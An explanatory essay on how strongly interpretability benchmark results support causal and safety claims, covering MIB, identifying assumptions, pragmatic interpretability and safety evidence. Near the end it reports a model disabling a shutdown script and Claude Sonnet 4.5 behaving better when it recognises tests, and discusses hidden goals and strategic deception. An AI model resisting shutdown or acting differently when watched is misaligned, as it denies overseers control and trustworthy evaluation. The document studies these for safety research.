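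### Five claims, from weakest to strongest

Suppose method A comes first on a leaderboard and method B second. The table lists five things that people might conclude about A.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Assumption that could break it |
|---|---|---|
| A outscores B under this protocol | Both scores on the same test data, with a gap larger than the variation between runs | The researchers tuned A and B with equal care |
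| A's outputs predict interventions on held-out inputs | Predictions fixed before anyone runs the interventions, on inputs that A hasn't seen | The tested interventions are like the ones people care about |
| A recovers planted mechanisms | Networks with a known mechanism, and a count of the parts A gets right and wrong | The networks use only the mechanism their designers intended |
| A finds a mechanism the network uses | Interventions on a natural network, recordings of ordinary runs, and controls that lack the mechanism | The interventions reveal the pathway and don't activate a dormant one |
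| A finds the only correct mechanism | All of the above evidence about the natural network, and tests or a proof that rule out every rival | The list of rivals is complete, and one correct description exists at that level |

The order reflects how ambitious the claims are, but a stronger claim doesn't always imply the weaker ones. A method could recover every planted circuit and still predict little about a language model, because planted circuits may be unlike natural ones.

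A claim about held-out interventions depends on which interventions the benchmark includes. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) defines this set as the population of tests over which researchers average a metric. Suppose a circuit correctly predicts 95% of interventions on single heads but only 40% of interventions on pairs, perhaps because it leaves out backup heads. If 90% of the tests involve single heads and the rest involve pairs, the average score is 89.5%. With an even split, it is 67.5%. Both figures are correct, but readers need to know the mix of tests to interpret them.

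Many papers go wrong when they claim that the network uses a particular mechanism. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sorts evidence with the "causal ladder", which runs from associations through interventions to counterfactuals (what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different). A probe that detects sentiment with 92% accuracy on new data shows only an association, because the network may not use the information that the probe extracts. Activation patching provides interventional evidence. According to the paper, most "counterfactual" claims in interpretability rest on interventional evidence, and researchers often claim more than their evidence supports.

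Researchers have come closest to the strongest claim in narrow settings. For example, He and colleagues ruled out every rival pair of heads at their chosen threshold, but this established only the mechanism's location.

### Does MIB show real progress?

Mueller and colleagues write in their abstract that MIB's findings increase "our confidence that there has been real progress in the field". They are more definite in their introduction, where they call the results evidence of both clear differentiation between methods and real progress.

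There is a good case for the abstract's wording. The leading methods do far better than random edge scores, and EAP-IG, designed as an improvement on EAP, usually matches or beats it. Mueller and colleagues also chose two of the four tasks because interpretability researchers had hardly studied them, so the methods are less likely to have been tuned to those tasks. And "increases our confidence" is a modest claim, since a result can raise confidence without being conclusive.

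The introduction's version is harder to defend. Clear differences between methods aren't evidence of progress by themselves, since even the length of each method's code would separate them clearly. The results, including those on new names and objects, support the claim if progress means getting better at finding parts that control the output under MIB's interventions. The only direct evidence on whether methods are getting closer to the mechanism the network uses comes from the planted circuit, where one version of EAP-IG did better than EAP, but the version that leads the main ranking did slightly worse than EAP.

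Mueller and colleagues make a stronger claim about the carry variable in addition, which no baseline could locate well. They write that "future submissions that beat baselines will require genuine progress". But just before this, they say the models may have no such variable. In that case, a submission could beat the baselines without genuine progress, by using an alignment map flexible enough to compute the carry itself.

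MIB's leaderboard is supposed to advise people who use interpretability tools, so its readers may want a one-line verdict. A careless one might be:

> EAP-IG is the best method for finding the circuits that language models use.

The baseline results support something like this:

Among MIB's baselines, EAP-IG over inputs had the best average CMD and CPR across four language models and four tasks when values from partner inputs replaced everything outside the circuit. Several other methods scored nearly as well. The scores don't establish that the models use the circuits these methods found.

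If that is too long for a leaderboard, "lowest average CMD with partner-input patching" is enough, and it still doesn't imply that the method has found the mechanism.

### Validation and identification

Lin and Liu argue that interpretability papers confuse validation with identification. A validation score, such as faithfulness, measures what changed when the researchers intervened. Identification means explaining why that change shows that the proposed mechanism is responsible, and it requires assumptions, called identifying assumptions, under which the causal conclusion follows.

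They list familiar threats for patching (dormant pathways), SAEs (dictionaries that aren't the only right one) and causal abstraction (alignments that the search itself created). For probing, they add that ablating a neuron may have no effect because the network has spread the information over many neurons, so the result doesn't show that the information is absent.

Lin and Liu follow the example of economics. An economist who claims that a training scheme raised wages has to explain why the people who joined it are comparable with those who didn't. The analogy is useful but imperfect. Economists often can't rerun history, whereas an interpretability researcher can run the same network on the same sentence with and without a patch to an attention head, and measure the patch's effect directly. The researcher then relies on assumptions to conclude that the head normally has this effect or that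 no other head does. Researchers can test many of these assumptions with further interventions, so they have less excuse than economists for leaving them unstated.

Lin and Liu carried out a two-stage audit to find out how often papers leave their identifying assumptions unstated. First, one person examined ten papers, partly by searching their main texts. None had a dedicated section on identifying assumptions, though six discussed some. Two coders then independently classified 30 papers and found no dedicated section in any. Depending on how one resolves the coders' disagreements, 19 or 26 of the 30 treated a validation score as support for a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions.

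The 0 out of 30 result shows only that no abstract mentioned a section on assumptions. The coders had just titles, abstracts and details such as the venue, and an abstract doesn't normally reveal whether a paper has such a section. Lin and Liu defend using abstracts on the grounds that readers see them first, but the 0 out of 10 from the main texts is better evidence that the sections are missing. They selected those ten papers deliberately instead of at random, and acknowledge that the audit can't estimate how common the problem is.

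The coders also often disagreed. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Kappa was 0.56 for the type of claim, 0.52 for whether a paper tested its claim, 0.43 for whether it substituted validation for identification, and 0.26 for how fully it disclosed its assumptions. When Lin and Liu compared another recoding with the settled codes for disclosure, kappa was 0.08. They take the disagreement about disclosure as a sign that papers don't state their assumptions clearly. It could just as well mean that the coding rules were vague, or that abstracts are a poor place to look for assumptions.

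None of this refutes the argument, which Lin and Liu say doesn't depend on the counts. If two different circuits can both be perfectly faithful, then faithfulness alone doesn't identify the mechanism.

### Disclosure, sets of explanations and shared audits

Lin and Liu want researchers to state in the abstract whether they make a causal claim and, if so, what strategy supports it. In the main text, researchers would list their assumptions, with reasons for believing each one. They would test each core assumption, show how the conclusions would change without it, or say what finding would count against it. Finally, they would discuss what is left of the claim if the assumptions fail.

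Lin and Liu suggest three assumptions for Wang and colleagues' circuit: that the circuit includes every pathway for the task, that patching doesn't activate parallel circuits, and that the logit difference captures what matters about the behaviour. They complain that Wang and colleagues never addressed the concern about parallel pathways. This is rather harsh, since Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers. But a numbered list of assumptions would have made it obvious that the backup heads cast doubt on the first one.

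Lin and Liu acknowledge that such lists could turn into boilerplate, and they ask reviewers to tell substantive assumptions from perfunctory ones. They exempt papers that describe a model without making causal claims. That exemption seems right, although it might tempt researchers to delete the word "causal" while still implying causation.

*The Dead Salmons* also recommends that researchers report how well the best explanation fits, how uncertain the estimate is, how the method performs on a null model, and whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic. Researchers could follow its advice to report every explanation that fits even when there are too many to print. Chen and colleagues, for example, could list the 11 connections that all their circuits shared and describe how the rest varied, which would give readers more information than any one circuit.

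Benchmarks would have to change to reward methods for reporting more than one possible circuit. MIB scores one ranking of edges per submission, so a method gains nothing by reporting another ranking that fits equally well. On planted models, a benchmark could score sets of circuits much as statisticians judge confidence intervals, by how often the set contains the right circuit and how large it is. The score has to penalize large sets because the set of all possible circuits always contains the right one but is useless.

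Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers can post successful and failed replications and criticisms of a paper at any time, and where the community turns good practice into guidelines. The platform would also record which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on, so that readers could see which other claims are in doubt when one result fails. They cite MIAME, a standard for reporting gene-expression experiments, as a precedent, but warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

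Software could do some of the auditing. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes MechEvalAgent, an AI system that audits interpretability research by running its code. In one case, rerunning the code gave a metric that differed from the reported value by more than 8%. The system caught problems that human experts had missed, and the experts found 20 issues that it had missed. They also disagreed about what counts as generalisation. MechEvalAgent might accept evidence that the early layers of a new model did the same job, but the experts considered this insufficient. Rerunning the code can show whether an experiment produces the reported number, but someone still has to judge whether that number supports the claim.

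*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) grades four families of methods, including SAEs and probes, on falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability, and concludes that none currently meets all three standards. An audit should grade individual claims rather than whole families, because claims about the same method can differ in how falsifiable they are. For example, "this probe reads sentiment with at least 90% accuracy" is much easier to falsify than "this probe reveals what the model thinks", although both might describe the same probe.

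### Scoring usefulness instead

A pragmatist could avoid much of this by asking whether an interpretability tool helps someone do a job. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* made the best-known case for this in late 2025. The company's interpretability team had aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely, but was disappointed by its own and others' progress. It decided to measure progress with "proxy tasks", objective tests on current models that stand in for a larger safety goal. Nanda (2025) describes the same change in his team's work in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

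Google DeepMind's main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0% in Anthropic's existing tests. It had become much better at recognising tests, and behaved well when it did. Anthropic researchers found a direction in the model's activations associated with this recognition, and when they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better despite years of research. The researchers understood very little of how the model worked, and Google DeepMind concludes that partial understanding was enough.

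The team is equally critical of its own work on SAEs. It spent much of 2024 trying to reproduce activations more accurately with fewer active features, without knowing how much a given improvement mattered. It says it learned far more from practical tests. For example, it had expected probes built on SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't.

Usefulness benchmarks also need to compare tools with simple baselines. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. An interpretability tool that reached the same answer would have added nothing. Improving on such baselines is a demanding standard, and the tools that Karvonen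 and colleagues tested didn't meet it.

A benchmark can score usefulness and still test understanding. In a proxy task, researchers may try to discover a hidden goal that colleagues have trained into a model, or to predict the result of an intervention. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* accepts any falsifiable prediction as a proxy task if understanding the phenomenon matters for safety. A realist would want many of the same tests.

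*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticises the programme for judging interpretability tools by a chosen downstream metric. One commenter on the original post argued that Newton and Darwin could never have predicted the uses of their theories, so demanding a route to impact may steer people away from important science. The team concedes that curiosity-driven work may produce the biggest insights and wants part of the field to continue it. But it argues that the next researcher to join the field would probably do more good on practical tasks.

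A realist worries more specifically that a tool can work for reasons unrelated to the explanation attached to it. Subtracting the "evaluation awareness" direction might make Sonnet 4.5 less likely to recognise a test, or it might make the model behave worse for some other reason. Either effect could produce the 8%, but only the first would make 8% a reasonable estimate of how the model behaves outside tests. The usefulness of this result therefore depends on whether the explanation is true.

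Pragmatists can reply that they know about this problem. Google DeepMind's team calls it a core difficulty of such projects, and researchers can investigate it by subtracting random directions of the same size or by checking whether the model still recognises tests in other ways. *The Dead Salmons*, which is sympathetic to pragmatism, says that usefulness benchmarks need null models and estimates of uncertainty as much as other benchmarks do. Pragmatists can also say that a false account does no harm where the tool has a good record. For example, sailors navigated successfully with charts of the heavens that put the Earth at the centre.

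The reply works as long as conditions stay the same. But the team wants to prepare for future models, which it can't study yet and expects to be qualitatively different. A tool's record on current models is weaker evidence about how it will perform on those, and knowing why the tool works would help to predict when it will stop working. The team gives the example of a lie detector that only catches explicit thoughts like "I should lie now", which would get a top score on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. The pragmatist can fairly point out that a true account of today's model might not apply to its successor either, so both sides need to test their tools again on each new model.

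### Explanations as safety evidence

An explanation becomes safety evidence when someone uses it to argue that a model is safe to release or that a safeguard will work. Barez and colleagues warn that guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. How much understanding is needed depends on what the explanation is meant to show.

Researchers who say they have *found* a dangerous mechanism need good evidence that the model uses it, but they don't have to show that their description is the only correct one. Even a partly wrong description can be valuable if it leads them to a harmful behaviour that they then confirm by testing the model.

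If developers say that a monitor or an edit will *control* the behaviour, they need predictions that hold on new inputs, including inputs from people trying to defeat the safeguard. They also need to consider redundancy. Suppose the output of the earlier network with two copies, a and b, were a harmful action. A developer who found the perfectly faithful circuit {a} and disabled it would expect the action to stop, but b would still produce it.

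Claims of absence, such as "this model has no hidden goal", are the hardest to support. If ten explanations of the whole model fit the evidence and none includes a hidden goal, we don't need to know which is right. But the ten have to include every serious candidate, and nobody knows how to guarantee that for a large model. The interviewer Robert Wiblin reported in 2025 that Nanda saw no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. If Nanda is right, interpretability can add evidence that a hidden goal is unlikely but can't rule one out.

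A benchmark score supports a safety argument only if it carries over to the model in question. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and a method that never raises false alarms finds nothing. If the method detects 90% of hidden goals, as it did on models with planted ones, the chance falls to about 1%. If it detects only 30% of naturally arising ones, the chance is still about 7%. The benchmark establishes only the detection rate for planted goals, so the safety argument depends on how close the rate for naturally arising goals is to 90%.

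*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) offers a rubric for grading such evidence. To be rated "reasonable" on construct validity, a study has to define what it measures, distinguish it from similar things (such as strategic deception from flattery), and test or address other explanations of the result. Even a study that does all this supports only moderate confidence under the rubric. By that standard, if nobody has compared a "deception feature" with features for flattery or role-play, its activation would be a reason to investigate a model further, but a lack of activation would be a poor reason to release the model.
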